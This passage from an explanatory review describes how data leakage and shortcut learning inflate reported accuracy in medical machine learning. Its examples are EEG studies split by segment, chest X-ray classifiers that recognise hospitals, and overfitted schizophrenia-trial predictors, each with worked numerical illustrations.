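Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison for EEG in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, using recordings from 49 people with Alzheimer's dementia and 49 who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment. They cut five minutes of signal from 19 electrodes into two-second segments, which gave up to 150 segments per person, each with 9,500 numbers. They reused a published convolutional network without tuning it.

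The network's accuracy was 99.8% with random segments held out and 53.0% with whole people held out (95% interval 43% to 65%). The patients were on average ten years older than the comparison group, which could have helped the network tell the two groups apart, but it still did no better than chance on new people.

A second experiment used recordings from 14 people with epilepsy, and the network had to decide whether a 1.5-second segment came from a seizure. Accuracy fell from 79.1% when segments were split at random to 65.1% when the network was tested on new patients. This 14-point gap is much smaller than the 47-point gap for Alzheimer's because each patient contributes both seizure and non-seizure segments, as in the activity data, where each person also contributes to more than one class. With a random split, the network may still benefit from having seen the same patient's other seizures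 or other parts of the same seizure.

Even for a detector tailored to one patient, all segments of a seizure should be on the same side of the split, because the detector will have to find future seizures. Brookshire and colleagues consider such detectors less practical because each patient would first need a large set of labelled recordings.

Brookshire and colleagues also examined 63 papers, all published since 2018, that applied deep neural networks to EEG to identify a psychiatric or neurological condition. Only 17 (27%) clearly kept each person's segments together in every analysis. Another 39 (62%) split the segments without regard to person, 3 used both methods and 4 were unclear. The 62% may be somewhat too high, because they included papers that described cutting recordings into segments but did not mention grouping them by person. Some of those papers may have grouped the segments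 without reporting it. The 39 also include papers that deliberately trained a separate model for each patient.

### Recent studies and large pretrained models

Recent reviews found that the practice was still common in the papers they covered. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* (Racz and Csukly, 2026) reviewed 95 papers, of which 41 split by segment. Another common error, found in 34 papers, was to choose the most informative features using the test data as well as the training data. Median accuracy was 97% in analyses with either error and 86% in those with neither.

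These analyses used different data and methods, which could explain part of the difference. *The AHEPA EEG benchmark* (Miltiadous, Ntetska and colleagues, 2026) avoids the differences in data by reviewing 46 studies of the same 88-person dementia dataset. The average accuracy for distinguishing Alzheimer's patients from healthy people was 90.8% across all the studies and 82.1% in those with the most rigorous validation.

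Poor reporting makes it hard to judge how widespread the problem is in MRI studies. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*, a review from August 2026, found that about 31% of studies cut images into slices or patches, and that few of those using convolutional networks reported splitting the data by person.

For a controlled comparison in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, Aggul (2026) trained random forests on two-second EEG segments from 121 children, about half of them with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and separately on segments from 149 adults, 100 of them with Parkinson's. When he held out people instead of segments, balanced accuracy fell from 95.6% to 61.0% for ADHD and from 92.0% to 56.2% for Parkinson's. Neighbouring segments overlapped by half, so his random split also put identical stretches of signal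 in both the training and test data.

Developers pretrain large EEG models on thousands of hours of mostly unlabelled recordings, typically by having them reconstruct hidden parts of the signal. They then adapt each model to a task with a small labelled dataset. One such model, REVE, was pretrained on about 60,000 hours of EEG from 25,000 people. Pretraining on so much data might lead a model to rely on general features of brain activity instead of individual quirks.

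Racz and Csukly tested this by passing five-second segments through REVE and training a linear classifier on its output to detect schizophrenia. Accuracy depended heavily on the split in all three of their datasets:

| Dataset | People | Random split of segments | Split by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow, adolescents | 84 | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| Warsaw, adults | 28 | 98.3% | 73.1% |
| Budapest, adults | 77 | 88.8% | 59.4% |

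The linear classifiers in the knee-injury study by Karbalaie and colleagues lost much less, but they had only ten features, whereas REVE describes each segment with 512 numbers. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can divide any d + 1 points in general position into two classes in every possible way. So if each person's segments form a tight cluster, a linear classifier in 512 dimensions can give all 84 people their training labels, whatever those labels are.

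*The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (Lin, Wu and Jung, 2026) measures how strongly REVE and two other pretrained models, LaBraM and CBraMod, encode identity, using the share of the variation in each model's output that lies between people. Across four datasets, this share was 13 to 89 times as large as for random numbers. Adapting the model to the task raised it further in every case.

They also re-examined *From Theory to Application* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which adapted LaBraM to detect raised stress in 18 students and reported a balanced accuracy of 90.5%. Wang's team assigned whole recordings to training or test before cutting them up, so no recording was in both, but a student with several recordings could be. The 90.5% was the best of four random splits, the worst of which gave 66.8%, and each test set had only two recordings with raised stress.

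Under a split by person, Lin and colleagues obtained between 43% and 50% on this dataset with the three pretrained models. The split may not explain the entire drop, because their version of the data was slightly smaller and their training settings differed. But 14 of the 17 students in their version had the same label in every recording, so recognising the student would usually have been enough to predict the label.

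Wang and colleagues also found that LaBraM averaged 81.0% with pretraining and 53.8% without it, and concluded that the model had learned something useful about stress from pretraining. The results of Lin and colleagues suggest that pretraining may instead have made the model better at recognising students. Either could raise the score when recordings from the same student are on both sides of the split, so these scores can't show which explanation is right.

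Recent benchmarks for pretrained EEG models mostly split data by person, according to Lin and colleagues, although at least one makes an exception for emotion recognition. Splitting by person does not keep the test people's data out of pretraining. *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026) compared the pretraining data of several models with the datasets used to test them. LaBraM's pretraining data included one of the test collections, so the model had probably been trained on the test people's signals, though not their labels. BIOT's pretraining data included seizure recordings from a test collection, with their labels.

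### When leakage makes little difference

Leakage between training and test data does not always inflate measured performance. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) deliberately introduced several kinds of leakage. They used functional connectomes, which are tables showing how closely the activity of each pair of brain regions rises and falls together. With 268 regions, each person has 268 × 267 / 2 = 35,778 features. They kept 5% of these and fitted ridge regression, a linear model that discourages large weights.

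They predicted age, reasoning test scores and ratings of attention problems in four datasets of young people. The table shows results for one dataset, with 424 to 605 people depending on the outcome. Each entry is the change in r, the correlation between predicted and actual values, compared with an analysis without leakage.

| Leakage | Age (r = 0.80 without leakage) | Reasoning (r = 0.30) | Attention problems (r = 0.01) |
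|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing features with the test data included | +0.03 | +0.17 | +0.47 |
| Duplicating 20% of the people | +0.04 | +0.14 | +0.28 |
| Relatives in both training and test data | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Correcting for scanning site on all data together | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.00 |
| Removing the effects of covariates on all data together | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.06 |

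Removing the effects of covariates (other variables, such as sex, whose influence researchers want to exclude) before the split made the predictions look worse than they were. Leakage inflated the results most where the real signal was weakest. Connectomes predicted age well without leakage, but appeared to predict attention problems only because of it.

Choosing features on all the data inflates results so much because there are so many features. Among 500 people, a useless feature typically has a chance correlation with the outcome of about 1/√500, or 0.045, and one in twenty has a correlation stronger than 0.088, positive or negative. Selecting the top 5% using all the data picks out features whose chance correlations extend to the test people, and the model then adds up about 1,800 of them. With 7,900 people, the corresponding threshold is only 0.022. This fits Rosenblatt and colleagues'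 finding that feature selection inflated results least in their largest dataset, which had almost 8,000 people.

Relatives made little difference partly because most people in the data had no relatives in it. When the team restricted the largest dataset to 563 pairs of twins, ignoring family ties in the split raised r by 0.04 for age and 0.02 for the other two outcomes. Twins are the same age, so matching a child to a twin in the training data would have revealed the child's age. The small gain suggests that a linear model of connectomes could not match twins well, whereas the MRI networks matched slices of the same brain almost without error.

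Small samples made the effect of leakage less predictable. In samples of 100 people from the largest dataset, ignoring family ties changed r for reasoning by between −0.34 and +0.25. With 400 people, the range was −0.12 to +0.13, and taking the median over ten repetitions of cross-validation narrowed it to between −0.02 and +0.04. Most of that spread was therefore noise from the choice of split. Even with repetition, choosing features on all the data still inflated r by 0.17 to 0.67.

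Rosenblatt and colleagues warn against assuming that the harmless cases are always safe. Neural networks can memorise their training data more easily than ridge regression can. Site could also matter a great deal if one hospital scanned all the patients and another scanned all the controls. The near-zero effect of site correction concerns only one processing step, so it does not show that a model would work at a hospital that was not in the training data.

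### Leakage across the sciences

Brain research is one of many fields with this problem. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews that had looked for leakage and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. The latest version of their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (May 2024), has 648 affected papers in 30 fields.

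Only some of these papers placed related records on both sides of a split. Of the 41 works on the list, 11 report dependence between training and test data. Eight of those report no other error, and they account for 108 of the 648 papers. Many of the other papers had no separate test set or used all the data to choose features. One review of legal prediction contributes 156 papers with a mixture of errors.

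The total also depends on where reviewers have looked. Medical fields dominate the list, which Kapoor and Narayanan attribute to medical researchers putting more effort into checking published work. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they suggest the true number is far higher, because systematic searches in many fields have found leakage in most of the studies sampled.

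## Chest X-rays: classifiers tested at another hospital

Although a split by person stops a classifier from recognising patients, it can still recognise the hospital, because scanners, image processing and the markers that technicians place beside the patient differ between hospitals. For chest X-rays, the groups to hold out are therefore hospitals.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) wrote that they knew of no earlier study that had tested whether neural networks for radiology work at outside hospitals. They gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three US hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network run by Indiana University. They trained a convolutional network on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both to detect signs of pneumonia. They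 reserved 20% of patients at these two hospitals for testing and used the Indiana X-rays only as an outside test. The table shows the AUC for each combination of training and test data.

| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Indiana test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

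The network trained at NIH and the one trained at Mount Sinai each did significantly worse at the other hospital than at its own. Neither did significantly worse at Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the AUCs there are uncertain by about 0.08 either way.

Cases may be harder at one hospital than at another, so comparing two networks at the same hospital is more informative than comparing one network's scores across hospitals. The NIH network scored 0.107 below the local one at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai network scored 0.033 below the local one at NIH. Labelling may explain part of these gaps. Software derived the labels at both hospitals from radiologists' written reports. At Mount Sinai, it counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so a network trained there learned this looser definition.

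The network trained at both NIH and Mount Sinai had the largest drop in the table, from an AUC of 0.931 on the two hospitals' patients combined to 0.815 at Indiana. Its AUC at Indiana was no lower than on NIH patients alone (0.733) or Mount Sinai patients alone (0.805), so the drop does not by itself show that the network failed at Indiana.

The pooled AUC of 0.931 is high because the test compares patients across hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's. In nearly three-quarters of the positive-negative pairs used to compute the pooled AUC, the positive case came from Mount Sinai and the negative one from NIH. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, gives an AUC of 0.861. Given its modest scores within each hospital, the network must have ranked at least 97% of those cross-hospital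 pairs correctly to reach 0.931.

### How a hospital becomes a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but not where the predictor will be used. Hospital identity can be a shortcut if a network can detect it and the disease is more common at one hospital than another.

Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH test images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. The metal tokens that mark the patient's left or right side were a strong clue, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

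A small example shows how much this helps a network. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 X-rays, and 400 patients at A have pneumonia but only 20 at B do. At both hospitals, a cloudy patch is visible in 60% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without it. The table shows how many patients of each kind have pneumonia.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy patch | 240 of 360 (67%) | 12 of 208 (6%) |
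| No patch | 160 of 640 (25%) | 8 of 792 (1%) |

A network that learns accurate probabilities from these data will give a clear X-ray from A a higher score (25%) than a cloudy one from B (6%), which is correct for these two hospitals. On the pooled data, ranking patients by the patch alone gives an AUC of 0.70, by hospital alone 0.79, and by both 0.86. Splitting the pooled data randomly or by person would give the 0.86. But within either hospital only the patch varies, so the AUC there is 0.70.

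Suppose the network is used at hospital C, where half the scanners produce images like A's, half produce images like B's, and pneumonia is equally common among patients imaged on each kind. The network still ranks every A-like image above every B-like image, so its AUC falls to 0.60, which is worse than using the patch alone. If all of C's scanners resembled A's, the AUC would stay at 0.70, but the estimated probabilities would be far too high if pneumonia were as rare at C as at B.

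Zech and colleagues tested this mechanism by varying how pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. They drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai, and kept the overall prevalence at 5% in every sample. The last column below, calculated from each hospital's prevalence, gives the AUC of a rule that predicts pneumonia from the hospital alone.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC, pooled test | AUC, Indiana | AUC, hospital alone |
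|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 | 0.76 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.76 |

When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the pooled test gave nearly the same AUC as the outside test. As the difference in prevalence grew, the pooled AUC rose by up to 0.16, but the AUC at Indiana did not improve. The networks trained on the four unbalanced samples all had lower AUCs at Indiana than the one trained on the balanced sample, which is consistent with the example of hospital C. However, because Indiana had only 39 cases, the intervals overlap (0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest AUC and 0.645 to 0.819 for the highest), so the experiment does not establish whether the shortcut made the networks worse at detecting pneumonia.

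### When every positive case comes from one source

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams trained detectors on positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another. In the example above, everyone at hospital A would be ill and everyone at hospital B healthy. A network could then classify every X-ray in the data correctly by recognising the hospital. Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers who studied these detectors, told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that the usual methods for reducing a confound do not work when it is perfectly associated with the diagnosis.

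DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical COVID-19 X-ray dataset by combining 408 COVID-19 X-rays from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 X-rays from NIH. They made a second dataset from two collections in the Valencia region of Spain, where they expected fewer differences between positive and negative images. Networks trained on either dataset had AUCs above 0.99 on held-out images from the same dataset. On the other dataset, their AUCs were 0.70 and 0.76, so they lost roughly half of their margin over chance.

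They also edited images to see what the networks relied on. They swapped the left-right markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and an X-ray of a patient without it. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the patient without the disease rose from about one in a million to one in two. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

A different definition of the disease could also have caused the drop, since published images probably show more obvious signs than images from everyone with a positive laboratory test. But the drop remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted the Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

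Testing at another hospital does not expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex about as well in outside data as in data from the training source. If COVID-19 is more common among men in both datasets, a network can raise its score on both tests by using sex to predict the disease. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube that is visible on the X-ray. A classifier that detects tubes could score well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

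### Children's X-rays and the files that hold them

Hospital identity is only one way an image's origin can reveal its label. A popular collection of children's chest X-rays, released by Kermany and colleagues in 2018, has a fixed training set of 5,216 images and an official test set of 624, with each image labelled normal or pneumonia. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on properties of each image file, such as its size, its width and height in pixels and its compression settings, without giving it the image itself.

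This classifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.992 in five-fold cross-validation within the training pool. When Vangala and colleagues trained it on that pool and tested it on the official test set, its balanced accuracy was 0.496, no better than chance. The normal and pneumonia images in the training pool must have differed in how they were stored or processed, and this difference did not carry over to the test set.

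To find out whether the images themselves also differed, they used a partition classifier, a model that tries to tell which of two sets an image came from. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run every image through a pretrained network to turn it into a list of features.
2. Label each image "training pool" or "official test", ignoring the diagnosis.
3. Train a logistic regression to predict that label, and measure its AUC on images left out of its own training.

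If the two sets were random draws from one collection, no classifier could tell them apart with an AUC systematically above 0.5. The classifier's AUC was 0.697 for all images, 0.664 for those with pneumonia and 0.898 for normal ones. For normal images, it chose the wrong set about 19% of the time, averaged over the two sets.

Vangala and colleagues checked the method by shuffling the set labels, which gave an AUC of 0.503, so the method does not find differences where none exist. They also applied it to their own split of the training pool into training and validation images, which kept each patient's images together, and got an AUC of 0.542. A separate search found no near-identical images across the official training and test sets, apart from 14 doubtful cases under a looser criterion, so duplicates are an unlikely explanation.

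A partition classifier can show that two sets differ, but not why they differ or whether the difference affects diagnosis. The cause cannot be determined from the records released with these images. However, one of the best networks, a vision transformer, did much worse on normal images, the class in which the two sets differed most. It correctly identified only 62.6% of normal images in the official test set, compared with 99.6% of pneumonia images.

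Neural networks could in principle use the same shortcut, because compression leaves faint traces in an image, but the experiment with file properties does not show that they do. They must have learned something that transfers, because the eight pretrained networks had AUCs between 0.893 and 0.974 on the official test set. (This range is 0.081 in the paper's results table but 0.026 in its text.) The best and worst of the eight differed by 0.060 in balanced accuracy, while the file-only classifier lost 0.496 when the test set changed.

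Many researchers pool all the images in this collection and split them again at random, which would hide the problem. About 89% of the images in a new random test set would come from the old training pool, where file properties reveal the label. Even if the file-only classifier did no better than chance on the rest, its balanced accuracy would be about 0.94. Vangala and colleagues cite two studies that pooled the images and reported accuracies of 93.7% and 98.8%. Vangala and colleagues' own vision transformer reached 85.8% on the official test set. The studies used different networks, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

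### One model in several places, and many models across studies

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them at NIH, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. One network's average AUC fell from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford over the findings labelled at both sites. Over the findings labelled at both NIH and Hanoi, its average AUC rose from 0.829 to 0.893. The rise probably reflects better labels, because panels of radiologists labelled the Hanoi images, while software extracted the NIH labels from reports. Poor labels lower the measured AUC even when the predictions are right.

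*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) includes an example of an obvious labelling error. An automatic labeller marked a report of nothing "to suggest pneumonia" as a case of pneumonia. Rafferty and Rajan also trained networks on each of four public datasets and tested them on the others. Performance dropped substantially, most of all on two scores that depend on how common a disease is, so differences in prevalence may account for part of the drop.

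In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, AUC also did not reveal a serious failure of the network. AUC measures only ranking, but a hospital needs a threshold above which the software raises an alert. With thresholds chosen at NIH, the network detected 42.4% of patients with fluid in the lungs at NIH and 0.8% at Stanford, or one patient in 121. Its AUC for this finding at Stanford was still above 0.82, so it ranked patients fairly well, but nearly all those with fluid scored below the NIH threshold. Choosing a new threshold on local cases could correct much of this without retraining.

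DeGrave and colleagues recommended auditing classifiers before clinical use with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether such maps could help detect individual errors at a new hospital. They combined the network's confidence with a measure of how strongly the map concentrated on the chest. Compared with confidence alone, this improved error detection by at most 0.011 in AUC, and in Hanoi it made detection worse for one network. The maps may still help to find shortcuts across a whole dataset, which is how DeGrave and colleagues used them.

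In *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, Chen, Li and Lin (2026) reviewed 171 studies of AI systems for a wider range of medical uses. The systems were approved for clinical use or already in use, and the studies covered 209,772 patients. The systems' average accuracy was 82.9% in studies whose patients came from the country or city where the system was developed, and 74.1% in studies whose patients came from elsewhere. Clinicians assessing the same cases averaged 77.3% in the first group of studies and 76.3% in the second. The AI systems were significantly more accurate than clinicians only in the first group.

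These averages are weaker evidence of a loss than a test of one model in two places, because the two groups of studies cover different models, diseases and patients. Suppose eye-disease systems are right 90% of the time and sepsis systems 70% of the time, wherever they are tested. If eye disease makes up 65% of the studies near the place of development and 20% of those elsewhere, the averages will be 83% and 74%, even though no system loses accuracy by moving.

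The clinicians' results are some evidence that the cases elsewhere were not simply harder. Harder cases should have lowered the clinicians' performance too, but their average fell by only 1 point, while that of the AI systems fell by 8.8. However, the two groups of studies involved different clinicians, and a disease that is hard for software may not be hard for doctors. Chen and colleagues also excluded 339 of 510 eligible studies because the studies lacked details of patients or performance. The review classified studies by city and country, so some of the "near" results may come from a hospital that contributed no training data.

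### The case for local models

A hospital that uses a model only for its own patients may not need it to work elsewhere. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, argues this in Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022). He accepts that a model based purely on biology should work everywhere, but says a patient's chance of readmission also depends on how a hospital discharges and follows up patients. If one readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto and Mumbai, Shah would suspect a mistake. He wants hospitals to share "recipes" for training and testing their own models, and worries that journals' demand for general models leads researchers to abandon ones that work well locally.

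The two-hospital example supports part of this argument. Using hospital identity made the network's probabilities more accurate at A and B, and did harm only when the network moved to C. But by Shah's criterion, a pneumonia detector should transfer, because it is meant to detect signs of disease in the lungs. If it fails at another hospital, it may be relying on something other than those signs at the original hospitals too.

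X-rays from a single hospital also fall into groups that a network can tell apart. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and it was right for all 6,254 test images. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with light and dark reversed. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the ward X-rays and 32.8% of the emergency ones, so a network could use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. The shortcut is weak here, since ranking these patients by department alone gives an AUC of only about 0.51. It could be much stronger in a dataset that includes both intensive-care patients and outpatients.

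A random split of a hospital's existing records is therefore a poor test even for local use. A better test uses patients who arrived after the training period and measures the AUC both overall and within each department and type of scanner. The hospital also needs to check the alert threshold on recent cases and repeat the tests when it replaces equipment or changes procedures. Shah himself says hospitals should always test the models they buy or build.

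A classifier's performance can change even within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a COVID-19 classifier had an AUC of 0.76 on test patients from its original dataset and 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution. Collection of the second dataset ended 11 months after collection of the first, but the two periods overlapped, so the second test was not purely on later patients.

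Local testing also requires enough patients with the disease. Indiana's 3,807 X-rays included 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95% interval for the AUC of the network trained at both other hospitals ran from 0.745 to 0.885. A small hospital with similar numbers would need results from other hospitals as well as its own records to tell a mediocre detector from a good one.

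## Schizophrenia drug trials: predictions tested in a trial left out

Drug trials follow written protocols, so records from two trials of similar drugs should contain fewer accidental differences than X-rays from two hospitals. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) used five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia to test whether a predictor built in one trial works in another. The drug company Janssen funded all five. The trials recruited patients at 194 sites on four continents, compared a drug with a placebo and rated symptoms on the same scale. Of the 1,962 patients who enrolled, 1,513 had ratings both before treatment and four weeks later.

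The trials used the 30-item Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS). The main outcome was remission, meaning a rating no worse than "mild" on eight core items at week four. Chekroud and colleagues also analysed three other outcomes: a fall of at least 25% in the total score, a fall of at least 50%, and the percentage change. Patients' outcomes differed considerably between trials.

| Trial | Patients | In remission | Score down by 25% or more |
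|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, first episode | 321 | 47.4% | 82.2% |
| Adults, chronic illness (1) | 430 | 30.0% | 48.4% |
| Adults, chronic illness (2) | 481 | 31.8% | 55.3% |
| Older adults | 99 | 24.2% | 32.3% |
| Teenagers | 182 | 31.9% | 25.8% |

The models had 217 predictors, all measured at the start. These included age, psychiatric history, symptom ratings, blood and urine tests, and whether the patient received the drug or the placebo. Some predictors were products of treatment and another variable, so that a model could learn that a characteristic matters only for patients on the drug.

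The main method was the elastic net, a form of regression that penalises large weights and can set many of them to zero. For each model, the team tried 400 combinations of the two settings that control the penalty and kept the one with the best cross-validated AUC. They then measured balanced accuracy for remission in four ways.

| Test patients | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Better than chance |
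|---|---|---|---|
| The same patients used for fitting | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 models |
| Patients from the same trial, by ten-fold cross-validation | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients in another single trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 pairs |
| Patients in the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

Random forests and the other outcome definitions gave the same pattern, although the forests fitted their own training patients even more closely.

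Summaries of the study often don't distinguish between these results. The paper's abstract mentions "high accuracy" within a trial, but this refers to the 0.72, which was not measured on new patients. PsychiatryOnline's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024) reported that the models "failed to break 50%" in other trials, but the average was 54%.

### How much of the fall comes from changing the trial

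Balanced accuracy was 0.72 for patients used to fit the model, 0.60 for patients from the same trial who were left out of the fitting, and 0.54 for patients from a different trial. Overfitting accounts for the first 0.12 of the 0.18 drop, because the trial stayed the same. The other 0.06 appeared when the trial changed.

The tests on another single trial isolate this second step better than the tests on pooled data, because the test patients change while the number of training patients stays almost the same. Each trial also counts equally in both averages, so one trial with unusually unpredictable patients cannot produce the difference.

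Even so, the change of trial may account for less than the full 0.06 difference, because the 0.60 is probably too high. The team chose among 400 settings using the same cross-validation that produced the reported score, so the winning setting may have scored well partly by luck. In the trial with 430 patients, a model that guesses at random has an average balanced accuracy of 0.50, with a standard deviation of about 0.026. The best of five independent guessing models would average 0.53 in that trial and 0.57 in the trial with 99 patients. The size of the bias is uncertain because the 400 settings were far from independent and the team selected among them by AUC, not balanced accuracy.

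Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, studied this problem using data whose features had no relation to the classes. They also tested nested cross-validation, in which an inner round chooses the settings using only the training part, and an outer round measures the error on patients not used in that choice. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* found that nested cross-validation gave unbiased estimates, while estimates from ordinary cross-validation were still substantially too optimistic even with fairly large samples.

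An earlier version of the schizophrenia analysis also suggests that the change of trial was not the main problem. Chekroud (2018), in *Why Validation Matters*, used 125 predictors and the 25% outcome. Models trained on half of a trial's patients had balanced accuracies between 48% and 60.6% on the other half. Models trained on four trials did about as poorly on the fifth, with balanced accuracies between 48.9% and 58.7%. However, halving the training data probably lowered the first set of scores, so the change of trial may still have had some effect.

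### Three explanations from the original study

One of the three reasons Chekroud and colleagues gave for why the models might not transfer is that patients may differ too much between trials, since a diagnosis of schizophrenia covers people at very different stages of illness. The test on a left-out trial would then measure new-population error, especially when the left-out patients are teenagers or older adults. But the models also transferred poorly between the most similar trials. The three pairs with better-than-chance results all came from the three adult trials, and this advantage did not hold consistently for other outcomes.

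The second possibility is that the trials did not collect the right data, or enough of it. The models had little information about patients' social circumstances, which had helped to predict outcomes in earlier work on first-episode psychosis. Data from more patients might also have helped the models learn finer differences between individuals.

Finally, outcomes may depend on a trial's context, such as its recruitment procedures, entry criteria or drug. A model built on one trial cannot learn the effect of something that is the same for everyone in it. Pooling four trials helps only a little, because it supplies four examples of context.

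Chekroud and colleagues suggested that large mental health providers could avoid part of the problem by testing a model on later patients in the same system, as a hospital can with a model for its own use. A company that wants to predict outcomes in its next trial still needs to test its model on a trial left out of the training data.

### Too many predictors for the sample

Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, argued that the number of predictors was a sufficient explanation. As researchers add predictors to a model, its accuracy on new cases often rises and then falls, because each extra weight gives the model another way to fit noise.

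They obtained data from 18 placebo-controlled trials of two related antipsychotics, risperidone and paliperidone, including the five trials in the original study. Four-week outcomes were available for 4,634 patients. They kept only 33 predictors: the 30 PANSS items, age, sex, and whether the patient received a drug or a placebo.

In their first experiment, they stopped training and testing on patients from different trials. They mixed patients from all 18 trials and drew random training sets of 1,032 to 1,414 people, the same sizes as in the original left-out-trial tests. They trained models with the 33 predictors alone, and again with random-number predictors added to match the original study's total (217 for the elastic net and 137 for the random forest).

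| Model | 33 predictors | With useless predictors added |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Random forest | 0.61 | 0.53 |

Adding useless predictors was enough to reproduce the original study's poor results without any change of trial. The number of predictors could therefore have caused those results, though this doesn't prove that it did. For the elastic net, all five of the original left-out-trial scores fell within the 95% intervals both with and without the added predictors, so they are consistent with either case. For the random forest, two of the five scores were lower than expected with 33 predictors alone. The original study's extra predictors were also real measurements, and some may have been informative.

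### What an extra predictor costs

Ordinary linear regression shows how useless predictors do harm. Suppose that the outcome is a weighted sum of p features plus noise with variance σ², and that the features follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Σ. Regression estimates the weights from n patients, whose features form the matrix X. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, give a short proof of the resulting error:

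1. The estimated weights differ from the true ones because they absorb some of the noise. For a given X, these differences average zero and have covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹.
2. For a new patient, the squared prediction error that they cause averages σ² times the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of Σ(XᵀX)⁻¹.
3. With Gaussian features, the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is Σ⁻¹/(n − p − 1). Σ then cancels, leaving the trace of a p × p identity matrix, which is p, divided by n − p − 1.

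excess error = σ²p / (n − p − 1)

This is the error added to σ², the error that would remain even if the true weights were known. The formula requires n to be greater than p + 1. The largest training set in the original left-out-trial tests had an n of 1,414. At that size, the excess error would be (217/1,196)σ², or 0.18σ², with 217 predictors and (33/1,380)σ², or 0.024σ², with 33.

Even an excess of 0.18σ² matters when the outcome is hard to predict. Suppose the features explain 10% of the outcome's variance, all of it through the 33 predictors. With a total variance of 1, σ² is 0.9. The excess error with 217 predictors is about 0.16, which is more than the 0.10 that the features could explain. R² on new patients is therefore −0.06, compared with 0.08 when only the 33 predictors are used.

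Predictions with a negative R² can still be useful for ranking patients. In this example, the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes is about 0.20 with 217 predictors and 0.29 with 33. Those correlations give accuracies of roughly 56% and 59% for predicting whether each patient will do better or worse than average. The gap is similar to the one Hieronymus and colleagues found for the elastic net.

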